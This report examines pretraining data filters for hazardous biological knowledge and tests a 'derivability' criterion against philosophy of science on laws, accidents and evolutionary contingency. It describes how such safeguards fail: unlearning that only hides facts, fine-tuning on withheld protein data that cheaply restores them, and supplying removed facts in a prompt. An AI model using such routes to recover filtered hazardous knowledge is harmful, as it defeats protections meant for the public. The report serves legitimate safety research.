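# Scientific laws, contingent facts and derivability as a criterion for filtering AI training data

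## What a training filter does, and the proposal to sort knowledge by derivability

A pretraining filter removes chosen material from an AI model's training data before training begins. Developers filter for many reasons, including quality control, but this report is about safety filters, which are meant to keep out technical material that could help someone do serious harm, above all in chemistry and biology. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said in the documentation for an openly released model that it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge".

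One proposal is that the filter should keep general principles, because a capable reasoner could work them out again anyway, and remove contingent particulars. These are facts that could have been different under the same laws of nature and that reasoning alone would not recover.

### How a filter works

Pretraining is the first and longest stage in building a language model. The developer collects a very large body of text, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and repeatedly adjusts the model's numerical parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token. The finished model can answer questions about chemistry because learning patterns in the text improved its predictions, not because anyone entered the facts one at a time. Models of proteins learn in much the same way, by predicting hidden positions in sequences of amino acids. As an example of the scale involved,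 O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, and they did not try to compete with the best models of that size.

No group of people can read that much, so developers use a classifier, a program that assigns inputs to categories, as an email spam filter does. They train it on labelled examples of hazardous and harmless text so that it can score new documents. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues describe a simple version they built at the AI company Anthropic. It scores every document for harmfulness and removes those above a threshold, so a lower threshold removes more. They compared scorers ranging from a string match, which measures how densely a document mentions names on a list of hazardous entities, to a large language model with a written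 definition of harmful content in its prompt.

In EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues filter documents in two stages. The first stage picks out documents that contain at least two terms from a list of about 6,000, a figure given in the blog account of the work. Roughly nine in ten documents contain fewer and pass without further review. A small language model, which the team trained partly on papers labeled by experts, then reviews the rest. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their classifier marks tokens, and training either ignores the marked tokens as prediction targets or replaces them with a blank, so an otherwise harmless article can stay in the corpus even if two of its sentences are filtered.

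A classifier can miss hazardous material or flag harmless material. Recall is the share of the hazardous material that it catches, and precision is the share of the material it flags that is hazardous. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported a recall of 94.8% in tests, with no harmless conversations flagged, for a classifier that screens users' conversations about nuclear weapons. That classifier doesn't filter training data, but recall and precision are calculated the same way.

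The reason to filter data before training is that removing knowledge afterwards has worked badly. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a forum post that summarises a set of experiments, describes a test that applies an "unlearning" technique to a group of unrelated facts, retrains the model on some of them, and checks whether the others come back. The others did come back, and no technique came close to halving the model's accuracy on them. This suggests that the techniques had mostly hidden the information instead of removing it.

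### Dual-use material and proxy knowledge

Knowledge is dual-use when the same content serves both harmful and legitimate ends. The course provider BlueDot gives the example of virology, where the same facts could help someone design a vaccine or a new pathogen. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about general scientific skill, and they call it an open question how far a filter can target only the harmful part. Most dual-use text is ordinary science, so a document can be dual-use without being malicious or suspicious.

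Proxy knowledge is specialist knowledge that is not itself dangerous but stands in for dangerous knowledge in tests and filters. Researchers need it because they can hardly publish an exam on the dangerous knowledge itself. The standard exam is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions whose biology part O'Brien and colleagues describe as covering "biothreat-related yet harmless" knowledge. Its makers removed operationally sensitive information before release, according to *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), which favors keeping dual-use knowledge in the model behind a special marker that users cannot supply, rather than deleting it. Rathi and Radford chose a proxy further from the hazard, with medicine as the knowledge to remove and biology as the knowledge to keep. Such proxies test whether a filtering method works, but they are weaker evidence about derivability. Facts in a medical exam may be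 easier or harder to reason out than the facts a real filter would target, and nobody can check publicly how closely they match.

A training filter can fail by removing too little, so that the model still learns the unwanted ability. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up basic French from scraps left in the data, such as a French phrase quoted in an English sentence. A filter can also remove useful science. Chen and colleagues found that the main harm from an over-aggressive filter was worse performance in harmless chemistry and biology. Opinions differ on which error is more worrying. EleutherAI, the research group that led the *Deep Ignorance* work, came to think that under-filtering is the more common problem, because its models lost little general ability when a blocklist removed around a tenth of the data. But that filter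 targeted a proxy, and the scores came from general benchmarks, which would not detect many of the losses a working biologist might notice.

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) illustrates both errors with a toy example in which a model's knowledge consists of six features: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. If a developer wants the model to know nothing about tigers, deleting the word "tiger" achieves little, because the features remain and anyone can restore the definition in a sentence. Deleting "striped" would do more damage to the concept of a tiger, but it would also damage the concept of a zebra.

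So the developer needs a rule for what to delete, and existing work does not provide one. O'Brien and colleagues say they did not try to draw the boundary in grey areas and instead used performance on WMDP as their target.

### The argument from derivability

The derivability proposal is an attempt at such a rule. The version below is a reconstruction from claims that different people have made for different purposes.

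- P1: Hazardous technical knowledge divides into general principles and contingent particulars.
- P2: A capable reasoner can rederive the principles but not the particulars.
- P3: Removing what a reasoner can rederive costs much and buys little, while removing the rest lasts.
- P4: The hazard depends on the particulars.
- P5: A filter can tell principles and particulars apart in text.
- Conclusion: Filters should remove particulars and leave principles.

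The closest earlier work is *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, which sorts information by whether an AI system could recover it unaided. The post lists some kinds as "very hard to rediscover from scratch", including biology, especially virology, and facts about the system's own situation, such as who runs the company that built it. Other kinds are probably recoverable given enough thinking time, including known classes of software vulnerability and known strategies of persuasion. This is the idea behind P2, but the post sorts whole topics. It puts all of virology on the hard side, although virology contains general principles as well as particular facts. It also doesn't assume that general ideas are easy to recover. It says that the language models of its day could not have rederived recursion, the programming pattern in which a procedure calls itself, which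 is one of the most general ideas in computing. P1 and P2 together require that a reasoner can recover general knowledge but not particular knowledge, and this has to be argued for.

A familiar argument in forum discussions of filtering is that a sufficiently intelligent model could, in principle, work out every existing dangerous technology from first principles, because people worked each one out once. If this is right, the half of P2 that says particulars are safe from rederivation is false, or true only for a while. But those people had laboratories, materials and years of failed attempts, so their work was partly discovery, by observation and experiment, and only partly derivation, which is reasoning alone from what one already knows. A model with no laboratory can only derive, and how much it can derive depends on its reasoning ability, its starting knowledge and the effort it spends.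 *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) argues that new knowledge ought to follow from combining the enormous amount already written down, but that language models seemed surprisingly poor at this compared with what a person who remembered all of it could probably do. This assessment applies to the models of mid-2025, and such assessments go out of date quickly.

P3 contains two claims. The first is that principles are hard to remove without harming legitimate users. This seems right, because principles appear everywhere, in school textbooks as much as in specialist papers, and legitimate users rely on them constantly. The second claim, that removing them "buys little", is less obvious. The forum post proposes removing the rediscoverable material as well, provided that someone monitors the model's written reasoning. Presumably this is because a model that has to work out a forbidden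 strategy step by step leaves a trail, while a model that remembers it need not. Removal would then have some value, because it would slow the model down and make its reasoning easier to observe.

O'Brien and colleagues partly support the other claim, that removing particulars has a lasting effect. To explain why filtering seemed to work for scientific knowledge when it had not reliably worked for toxicity, they hypothesize that scientific and engineering facts are precise and come from "only [...] a small subset of training documents", whereas a tendency to be rude needs no precise knowledge. This fits the proposal well, but their explanation relies on how rare a fact is in the data, while P3 relies on whether a reasoner could reconstruct it. A fact can be rare but easy to calculate, or widely published but impossible to calculate.

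The conclusion also depends on an assumption unstated in P3, that particulars can be removed with little loss of useful knowledge. The tiger example is a small counterexample. Its composite concepts are derivable, while the simple features they are built from are not, and harmless concepts share those features. Deleting "striped" would last because the model couldn't derive it again, but it would also damage the harmless concepts that rely on it. Whether real technical particulars are as widely shared as "striped", or confined to a few specialist papers that hardly anyone else needs, will vary by field.

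On P5, *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) is somewhat encouraging. The paper is about political censorship, but it notes that keyword matching removes specific facts and historical events fairly easily, while removing abstract concepts takes a more sophisticated, model-based filter. Keyword matching can easily find names and numbers, but it can't show whether a number follows from others on the same page, because derivability depends on how a sentence relates to everything else the reasoner knows. A more capable classifier might judge that relation from a written rule, though Chen and colleagues got mildly disappointing results with a written definition of harm. A classifier using that definition did best on their artificial test documents, but adding it as a second check made the real filter worse.

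### Durability and hazard

Durability is how well a gap in a model's knowledge survives better reasoning, further training or access to sources. Hazard is how much harm the missing knowledge could do. The derivability criterion covers only part of durability and does not address hazard.

Derivability does not measure danger. One test set in the unlearning experiments paired randomly generated names with randomly generated years of birth, so that learning some of the pairs would not help in guessing the rest. A filter based on derivability would remove these pairs because they cannot be derived, although they are harmless. The same post counts known classes of software vulnerability as probably rediscoverable, yet they are useful to criminals. A developer who applied the criterion to a whole training set would remove train timetables and football scores and leave in a good deal of risky material.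 The criterion can only work as a second step, on material that another test has already identified as hazardous.

This makes the argument depend mostly on P4, the one premise about where the hazard comes from, which could be true of one technology and false of another. Where general understanding is already most of what a person needs, deleting the particulars removes the durable part of the knowledge but leaves the dangerous part. BlueDot raises a similar worry that a model that has never read explicit instructions might still assemble them from scientific literature that looks benign. Shumailov and colleagues likewise argue that removing a forbidden term leaves the chemistry in place, so a user who describes the thing under another name may still get the answer. Someone who accepts P4 has to show, for the technology in question, that the principles are not enough without the particulars.

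Derivability helps predict whether filtering will last only when the missing knowledge would be recovered by reasoning. Underivable facts have no special protection against further training or against someone supplying the missing text. A short fact is, if anything, especially easy to paste into a prompt, and when O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models could use it. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, withheld viral sequences from protein models, which made the models worse on viral proteins. They then restored the lost performance by fine-tuning, a further and much shorter round of training, on the withheld data. For the largest model, this cost at most about 80 dollars of computing. Protein sequences look like typical underivable facts,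 so the result is evidence against assuming that knowledge will stay removed because it cannot be derived. However, this method requires the attacker to have the withheld data, and for a secret fact, obtaining that data might be harder than the fine-tuning.

### Five harmless test items

The distinction between principles and particulars is harder to apply than it sounds. For each item below, from ordinary science and cooking, the question is whether a filter based on that distinction would keep it.

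The law of conservation of energy is among the most general laws in physics. Physicists can derive it from the assumption that the laws of nature do not change over time, but it is not obvious that this assumption can be established by reasoning alone.

The gravitational constant sets the strength of gravity in Newton's law. No accepted theory yields its value, so people had to measure it, even though it looks like part of the law itself because it is the same everywhere, as far as anyone can tell.

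Some dates can be calculated, even though a date seems like a typical particular fact. An astronomer who knows the law of gravitation and the present positions and motions of the Earth, Moon and Sun can calculate when past eclipses occurred, including the total solar eclipse of 29 May 1919. The calculation still depends on particular facts, since those positions are particulars too. The unlearning experiments used the years of major events as a test set, on the ground that knowing some does not help with the others. Eclipses would be a poor choice for that set because their dates can be calculated.

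The gene for green fluorescent protein, which makes a certain jellyfish glow, is a long string of chemical letters that evolved over many generations. Anyone with the jellyfish and a sequencing machine can read it. There are two separate questions about someone who has neither: whether they could work out the string by reasoning, and whether they would need that exact string or just something that glows.

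A recipe may say to bake a loaf at 230 °C. The chemistry of starch and browning rules out 100 and 400 but doesn't single out 230, and the loaf would probably be fine at 220. A baker who knew no chemistry could find a temperature that works by experimenting for an afternoon.

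## Laws of nature and accidental truths

The first premise of the derivability argument, P1, divides hazardous technical knowledge into general principles and contingent particulars. Philosophers of science have debated a closely related distinction, between laws of nature and accidental generalizations, since at least the 1940s. A law of nature is a general truth that holds with some kind of necessity and supports claims about what would happen in other circumstances. An accidental generalization is also a general truth, but nothing in nature requires it to be true. If the two could be cleanly separated, a filter might keep the laws and delete the rest.

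### Gold and uranium

The standard example is a pair of claims, which van Fraassen states in *Laws and Symmetry* roughly as follows: every solid sphere of enriched uranium is less than a mile in diameter, and every solid sphere of gold is less than a mile in diameter. Both are presumably true, everywhere and at all times. A uranium sphere a mile wide could never exist, because uranium above its critical mass sustains a chain reaction. Nothing comparable rules out a gold sphere that size, but there isn't enough gold on Earth to make one, and probably not on any other planet.

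Generality does not distinguish laws from accidental truths. The gold claim is accidental, yet it mentions no place, date or individual object. Galileo's law of free fall gives the acceleration of falling bodies on one particular planet, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* allows that it may still be a law.

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, showed that excluding sentences that mention particular objects does not exclude every accidental truth, because the definition of a word can hide such a reference. Suppose a basket happens to contain only red apples. "Every apple in this basket is red" is not a law, and the rule would exclude it because it mentions a particular basket. Now suppose a language has the word "ferple" for anything that is either an apple in that basket or a sample of ferric oxide, which is also red. "Everything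 ferple is red" is true and universal and does not mention the basket, but it is no more a law than the first sentence.

Van Fraassen concludes that no general feature of grammar or meaning separates the gold sentence from the uranium sentence. This counts against P5, the premise that a filter can distinguish principles from particulars in text. For a keyword filter, the two sentences differ by one noun. A large language model might well classify them correctly, but only by using information about critical masses from its training.

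Two true generalizations about exactly the same objects can differ in whether they are laws. Dretske (1977), in *Laws of Nature*, takes it to be a law that diamonds have a refractive index of 2.419. Suppose that miners find all diamonds, and nothing else, in a rock called kimberlite. Then everything mined in kimberlite has a refractive index of 2.419, but it doesn't follow that this is a law. A mining company's spreadsheet could list every diamond's refractive index correctly without stating the law.

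### How laws behave differently from accidents

Philosophers usually distinguish laws of nature from accidental truths by saying that only laws support counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different. Van Fraassen repeats Nelson Goodman's example, in which all the coins in Goodman's pocket were silver. It doesn't follow that a nickel would have been silver if he had put it in his pocket. But because silver melts at about 960 °C, a silver coin that stayed cool would have melted if someone had heated it to that temperature. In Dretske's example, every marble in the history of the universe is red. It follows that nobody will ever make a blue one, but not that nobody could.

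Van Fraassen doubts that this test does much on its own to separate laws from accidental truths. A speaker may correctly say that a match would have lit if struck, and then deny that it would have lit if struck while wet. The first claim holds only because the speaker silently assumes the match is dry, and a speaker can hold any fact fixed in this way, whether or not it is a law. He suspects that philosophers have relied on the test only where they already believed the outcome was physically necessary.

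Confirmation also distinguishes laws from accidental truths. Goodman held that only lawlike statements, those that would be laws if they were true, gain support from their instances. Dretske illustrates the idea with ten tosses of a fair coin. Before the first toss, the probability that all ten will land heads is (1/2)¹⁰, a little under one in a thousand. After nine heads it is 1/2, because nine of the ten chances for the generalization to fail have passed. But the nine heads are no evidence about the tenth toss, which still has a 1/2 probability of landing heads. By contrast, each sample of copper wire that conducts electricity makes it more likely that the next one will.

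Goodman's rule is too strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. A room contains a hundred men, and the first fifty say that they are third sons. This makes it more reasonable to expect that the next man is a third son too, presumably because it suggests that someone invited them for that reason. No law of nature is involved. With suitable background beliefs, evidence can support almost any generalization.

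A reasoner can sometimes extrapolate accidental facts when they follow a pattern. If a filter deletes only half of a patterned set, the model may be able to guess the missing facts from the rest. The random birth years in the unlearning experiments had no such pattern.

Laws also seem to explain things. Dretske argues that a bare generalization can't explain its own instances. If all ten tosses of a coin land heads, it follows that the tenth does, but this doesn't explain why. He compares this to deriving Q from "P and Q", and concludes that a law must be more than a generalization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the opposite possibility, that laws are only generalizations and don't explain very much.

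### What makes something a law

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* distinguishes two broad camps. Regularity theorists think laws merely describe the patterns in what happens, while necessitarians think laws govern what happens.

The leading regularity account of laws is David Lewis's, which develops an idea of John Stuart Mill's. It compares all the deductive systems whose sentences are all true, where a system consists of some axioms and everything that follows from them. A system is strong if it gives a lot of information about the world and simple if its axioms are simple to state. These virtues compete. Listing every truth as an axiom would make a system very strong but far too complicated, and using 2 + 2 = 4 as the only axiom would make it simple but uninformative. Lewis holds that the laws are the generalizations that belong to all the systems with the best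 balance of strength and simplicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this account to the claims that all uranium spheres are less than a mile in diameter and that all gold spheres are. Quantum theory, together with truths about the nature of uranium, plausibly implies the uranium claim, and quantum theory is informative enough to belong in any good system. The gold claim would probably need its own axiom, which would complicate the system and add almost no information.

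Lewis's account ties lawhood to compression, because the laws come from the shortest summary that captures the most about the world. It is therefore the account closest in spirit to the derivability proposal, but it also raises a difficulty for it. A reasoner can derive the theorems from the axioms but can't derive one axiom from the others, since any axiom that followed from the rest would have been left out to make the system simpler. So if a filter removed the most basic laws, deduction would not restore them. A reasoner might still guess a missing axiom from its consequences, if enough of them survived the filter.

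A common objection is that simplicity depends on the people judging it, whereas the laws of nature should not. Lewis replied by requiring the axioms to use only terms for perfectly natural properties, which mark real similarities between things. This prevents anyone from making a system look simple by inventing a word like "ferple". He also hoped that one system would be far enough ahead of the others to count as best by any reasonable standard. That may be true of the actual world, but Lewis's hope is not an argument for it.

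The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another objection that bears more directly on P1. Some striking regularities depend only on how things started, such as the planets of the solar system orbiting in roughly the same plane. Adding one of these to a system makes it considerably stronger and only slightly less simple, so the regularity might count as a law on Lewis's account, although most people would call it an accident of history. Jaeger (2002), in *Humean supervenience and best-system laws*, also argues that Lewis's laws fail to support some counterfactuals, because his treatment of counterfactuals allows small breaches of law in nearby possible worlds.

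The best-known necessitarian account comes from Dretske, David Armstrong and Tooley (*The Nature of Laws*, 1977). They take a law to be a relation between properties, not a summary of the things that have those properties. In Dretske's notation, the law that all Fs are Gs has the form F-ness → G-ness. Being uranium, unlike being gold, brings with it being less than a mile across. Dretske compares this to constitutional law, which relates offices to one another. Whoever is president of the United States must consult Congress on certain matters, so a person who never became president would have had to do so if she had. A list of orders to the actual presidents could not guarantee this. Likewise, a law about uranium covers uranium that could have existed but never did.

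The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a thought experiment of Tooley's that shows how his view differs from Lewis's. In the example, a world has ten kinds of particle, which gives 55 possible pairings, counting each kind with itself. Physicists have studied 54 of them and found a separate law for each, with no connection between the laws. The particles of the remaining pair are so far apart, and move in such a way, that they can never meet. It seems reasonable to believe that there is still a law about what would happen if they did. On Lewis's view there is no such law, because nothing that happens in that world could settle what it is. Tooley's view allows for one, though nobody could derive it from the other 54 or discover it in a laboratory.

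Lewis objected that calling a relation "necessitation" doesn't explain how it can force anything to happen. Van Fraassen divides the problem into two tasks, saying what the relation is and showing that Fs are Gs when it holds between F-ness and G-ness. Armstrong replied that the relation is causation, holding between types of event instead of individual events. This helps, because we have independent reasons to believe in causation, but it doesn't explain what it is for one type to cause another. More recently, Eddy Keming Chen defended the view in *Laws of Physics* (2023) that laws are fundamental facts that govern the world by limiting what is physically possible.

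Marc Lange defines laws in terms of counterfactuals. He calls a set of truths stable if it includes everything its members logically imply and all its members would still have been true under any supposition consistent with the set. Suppose a set includes the accident that everyone in a certain room is sitting, and is consistent with somebody shouting "Fire!" If somebody had shouted, people would have stood up, so the set is not stable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lange argues that no stable set contains an accident, except perhaps the set of all truths, and he identifies the laws as the members of the smaller stable sets. Critics question whether counterfactual facts can determine which truths are laws. Most people would say that a match would have lit if struck because of the laws, and not that the laws are laws because of facts like that. Lange treats the counterfactual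 facts as more basic. His position is consistent, but it won't help a filter designer who doesn't already know which counterfactuals are true.

James Woodward puts less weight on whether a generalization is a law and more on how far it is invariant, meaning that it would still hold if someone intervened on the quantities it relates. Heating a metal bar, for example, lengthens it in proportion to the rise in temperature. This relation holds over a considerable range, but it fails if the bar melts or someone hammers on its ends. Invariance therefore comes in degrees, which suits sciences such as biology whose generalizations have exceptions. One objection is that many modest rules of thumb are also invariant to some degree, so the account blurs the line between laws and accidents. Woodward replies that explanation requires only invariance, and that a sharp line would hide differences of degree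 that matter to scientists. He may be right about science, but a filter has to either keep or delete each passage.

Some philosophers deny that there are laws of nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, van Fraassen does so partly because he thinks the accounts of Lewis and Armstrong fail and partly because he sees no good explanation of how anyone could rationally believe in a law. The usual objection is that ordinary claims, such as "the match would light if struck", seem to be true only if there are laws. Van Fraassen can answer that such claims depend on what speakers hold fixed in a given context, so science alone does not imply them.

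Nancy Cartwright objects to the laws in physics textbooks. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two masses, but if the bodies also carry electric charge, the actual force between them is different, so the law is false as a description of that force. If a physicist restricts the law to bodies that exert no other force, it becomes true but applies to almost nothing. John Earman and John Roberts reply that the law describes only the gravitational part of the force, but Cartwright denies that this component exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites their point that Einstein's equation for gravity has no exceptions written into it, so her objection does not apply to at least some candidate laws.

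A developer can sort the clear cases without settling this dispute. Beebee (2000) describes both main camps as trying to preserve the distinction between laws and accidents while disagreeing about what grounds it. But even where everyone agrees on the distinction, a developer can't tell from it what a reasoner can work out, which is a problem for the derivability proposal.

### Deduction from laws and starting conditions

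The standard model of how facts follow from laws comes from Hempel and Oppenheim. They proposed it as an account of scientific explanation. An explanation, on their model, is a deductive argument with this form:

- C₁, C₂, ..., Cₖ: statements of particular conditions
- L₁, L₂, ..., Lᵣ: general laws
- Therefore E: the thing to be explained

In a scientific explanation, the statement of what is being explained must follow logically from the premises, and it must not follow if the laws are removed. Hempel and Oppenheim's "Studies in the Logic of Explanation" gives the example of a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water, in which the mercury first drops and then rises. The conditions include the glass tube, the mercury inside it and the hot water. The laws concern how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. Together, the conditions and laws imply that the glass will expand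 first, making more room for the mercury, and that the mercury will then expand more than the glass did.

A prediction has the same form. The only difference is whether someone knows E before constructing the argument. In the eclipse calculation, the laws of motion and gravitation are L, and the positions, motions and sizes of the Earth, Moon and Sun are C.

The same method can yield laws. Newton's law of gravitation implies that a body near the Earth's surface falls with acceleration g = GM/R², where G is the gravitational constant, M the Earth's mass and R its radius. The measured values give about 9.8 metres per second squared, which is Galileo's result. Hempel and Oppenheim point out that this derivation requires particular facts about the Earth as well as Newton's laws. The same calculation with the Moon's mass and radius gives a much smaller acceleration.

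Johannes Kepler's third law, which relates the length of a planet's year to its distance from the Sun, follows in a similar way. For a planet of mass m in a circular orbit of radius r, the Sun's gravitational pull is GMm/r², where M is now the Sun's mass. A planet with a year of length T needs a force of 4π²mr/T² to stay on that circle. Setting the two forces equal and cancelling m gives T² = (4π²/GM)r³, so the square of the year's length is proportional to the cube of the distance. Real orbits are ellipses and the planets pull on one another, so the law is slightly inaccurate. Kepler found the pattern in astronomical observations. He could not have derived it this way, because Newton published the theory decades later.

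Whether a fact is derivable therefore depends on what else the reasoner knows. Hempel and Oppenheim criticize the idea that certain properties of compounds and organisms are unpredictable in an absolute sense. They say that it makes no sense to ask whether something is predictable until someone specifies the available theories. In 1871, Dmitri Mendeleev used regularities among the known elements to predict a new one, germanium, and correctly describe several of its properties. Chemists did not find it until 1886. Someone without the periodic table could not have made that prediction, even though the laws of chemistry were the same.

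Whether something is a law depends on the world, but whether it is derivable also depends on the particular reasoner. As Dretske says, laws do not begin to be laws when people become aware of them. They were presumably the same a thousand years ago.

### Two divisions

Contingent facts depend on history or starting conditions as well as on the laws of nature. They include accidental generalizations and single events. Some laws are derivable and some are not, and the same is true of contingent facts.

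| | Derivable | Not derivable |
|---|---|---|
| **Law of nature** | Kepler's laws, from Newton's laws | Fundamental laws, and the measured constants in them |
| **Contingent fact** | The date of an eclipse, from the laws of motion and the positions of the Earth, Moon and Sun | A record of coin tosses |

Fundamental laws are underivable in the sense that no deeper law implies them. A reasoner with plenty of recorded observations might infer one, as people originally did, but could not deduce it from the other laws. The same is true of the gravitational constant.

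A law of nature can be necessary and still be impossible to discover by reasoning alone. Some philosophers hold that the laws could not have been otherwise because, for example, it is part of what charge is that like charges repel. This might seem to imply that a sufficiently good reasoner could work out the laws without observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that defenders of the view reply with Saul Kripke's argument that people can learn some necessary truths only by investigating the world. The usual example is that water is H₂O.

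The date of an eclipse is contingent because the Moon might have started out somewhere else, but it can be derived from where the Moon is. The claim that no gold sphere is a mile across may also be derivable, although it is the standard example of an accidental truth. A reasoner could conclude it from how little gold there is and how widely it is scattered. The same claim about uranium would require quite different reasoning, but a model could derive both, so it would not matter for this purpose that one is a law and the other an accident.

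A record of a hundred fair coin tosses is one of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) equally likely sequences, so a guess would almost certainly be wrong. If the laws governing the coin are deterministic, someone with complete information about each throw could calculate how it landed. But nobody records the exact speed and spin of every toss, and most of the history behind most contingent facts is probably unrecorded too.

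Many technical values are harder to classify than the examples in the table. Laws of nature determine the melting point of silver and the refractive index of diamond. In principle, both values should follow from quantum theory and facts about the atoms involved, but chemists and physicists originally found them by measurement. Whether a model trained without these values could calculate them would depend on the accuracy required and the computing power available.

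The division between laws and accidents therefore can't support P1 and P2. Suppose a developer kept the laws and deleted eclipse tables because eclipse dates are contingent. A capable model could recalculate the dates unless the filter also removed the positions and motions of the Earth, Moon and Sun. The same filter would keep the gravitational constant, although deleting it would leave a gap that the model could not fill by reasoning from the other laws. Generality doesn't help either, since the gold claim is general and the constant is a single number. P3, the premise that some gaps last and others don't, depends only on what the model can recover. To use it, the developer has to determine whether the model could derive each deleted item from what it would still learn after filtering.

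## Evolutionary contingency and whether biology has laws

Much of the material a safety filter targets is biological, and philosophers disagree about whether biology has any laws of its own. If it has none, a filter that kept laws and deleted contingent facts would delete most of what a biology textbook teaches, apart from the chemistry. The philosopher John Beatty made the best-known argument that biology has no laws of its own.

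### Replaying the tape of life

Beatty starts from a thought experiment by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, in which someone rewinds a videotape of the history of life to a point in the distant past, erases everything that happened afterwards and lets it run again. *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories* quotes Gould's prediction that any replay would take evolution down a radically different path. Gould accepted that invariant laws of nature limit what organisms can be like, but he thought the limits were so broad that they left open nearly all the details people care about, including whether humans would exist.

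Gould was mainly writing about details. Beatty (1995), in *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis*, makes a similar claim about generalizations. He holds that every generalization about the living world is one of the following:

- (a) a mathematical, physical or chemical generalization, or a deductive consequence of such generalizations plus initial conditions; or
- (b) distinctively biological, in which case it describes a contingent outcome of evolution.

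It follows that there are no laws of biology, because a law has to be more than contingently true. Organisms still obey the laws of probability, motion and organic chemistry, but those are not usually called biological laws. Beatty takes no position on whether the laws of physics are contingent in some deeper way.

The phrase "plus initial conditions" in the thesis could leave nothing in (b). If physics is deterministic, a complete description of the early Earth would imply every later fact about life. Beatty responds in a note that the distinction depends on whether mathematics, physics and chemistry can fully explain a generalization or whether it also needs an evolutionary explanation.

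### The Krebs cycle and Mendel's first law

The Krebs cycle is a loop of eight chemical reactions that helps oxygen-using cells get energy from food. Beatty distinguishes two generalizations about it. The first is that certain substances, with certain enzymes and at certain temperatures, react in a certain way. This is a matter of chemistry and would be true whatever had evolved. The second is that oxygen-using organisms break down carbohydrates by a series of reactions that includes these eight. This is true only because those organisms have genes for the right enzymes, so it depends on evolutionary history.

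Hans Krebs, who established the steps of the Krebs cycle, later tried to explain why it is so common. One of his arguments was that a simpler series of reactions would also break down acetic acid, the cycle's starting material, but would yield less usable energy. Some organisms, however, use a shortcut that bypasses two of the steps. Someone who knew only chemistry might therefore guess that many organisms would use something like the Krebs cycle, but would have to look at organisms to find out which ones do.

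Beatty's other main case is Mendel's first law. Sexual organisms carry their genes in pairs, and the law says that half of an organism's gametes (its eggs or sperm) receive one member of each pair and half receive the other. But genes affect how gametes form, and some genes get into more than half of them. The 50:50 split is therefore an evolved trait, and biologists still debate why it is so common. Beatty draws the same conclusion about the Hardy–Weinberg law, a basic principle of population genetics, because it follows from Mendel's.

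The derivation is short. Suppose a gene has two versions, A and a, with frequencies p and q, where p + q = 1. If organisms mate at random, a proportion p² of the offspring will be AA, 2pq will be Aa and q² will be aa. In a large population without selection, mutation or migration, the frequency of A in the next generation's gametes is

p² + ½(2pq) = p(p + q) = p,

so it stays the same. The ½ is Mendel's first law. If Aa organisms instead put A into 90% of their gametes, the frequency would be p² + 0.9(2pq). Starting from p = 0.5, it would rise to 0.7 in one generation.

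Anyone can check this algebra without looking at an organism, but we have to observe organisms to learn whether the right number for a particular gene is ½ or 0.9.

### Weaker and stronger contingency

Beatty distinguishes two senses in which a biological rule can be contingent. In the weaker sense, the rule can stop being true if the conditions that made a trait common change. For example, humans have much less body hair than their ancestors. Biologists have attributed this to parasites, heat or sexual selection, and any of these pressures may not last.

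In the stronger sense, contingency means that evolution can produce different outcomes from the same starting point, even under the same selection pressures. One reason is that mutations occur whether or not they would be useful, so useful ones may appear in a different order each time. Another is that different solutions can do the same job (functional equivalence). Beatty takes an example from Darwin, who thought that orchids had descended from a single species and had all needed insects to cross-fertilize them. Different species came to attract or trap insects with different parts of the flower, or with the same parts used differently.

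Functional equivalence also explains exceptions to Bergmann's rule, which says that within a species of warm-blooded animal, the races in colder places tend to be larger. A sphere of radius r has a surface area of 3/r for each unit of volume, so doubling the radius halves the area through which each unit of volume loses heat. But thicker fur and burrowing also keep an animal warm, so the physics shows only that a larger body would help, not that the animals will have one.

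In *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006), Beatty separates two ideas in Gould's thought experiment: that evolutionary outcomes are unpredictable, and that they depend causally on what came before. He illustrates unpredictability with simulated populations of a hundred organisms, in which gene frequencies start at the same value and, without selection, drift to different ones. A marble at the bottom of a bowl illustrates an outcome that does not depend on its history, because the marble could have rolled there from any side. Someone who knows the shape of the bowl can work out where the marble will stop without knowing where it started. If a biological outcome is like the marble, deleting its history from the training data would not stop a model from deriving it.

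Beatty accepts that contingency comes in degrees. One of his examples is the genetic code, which cells use to translate three-letter units of DNA (codons) into the amino acids that make up proteins. Francis Crick called it a frozen accident, because once organisms depended on the code, changing it would have altered many of their proteins at once. Beatty points out that the code isn't completely frozen, since mitochondria and some organisms use slightly different versions.

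The genetic code is a counterexample to any version of P1 that equates general knowledge with principles. It is about as general as anything in biology, but there are roughly 10⁸⁴ ways to assign the 64 codons to twenty amino acids and a stop signal. Even if chemistry favors some of these, it's hard to see how anyone could have derived the actual one. The code is also a problem for the assumption that particulars can be removed with little loss, because almost all of molecular biology uses it.

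### Replies to Beatty

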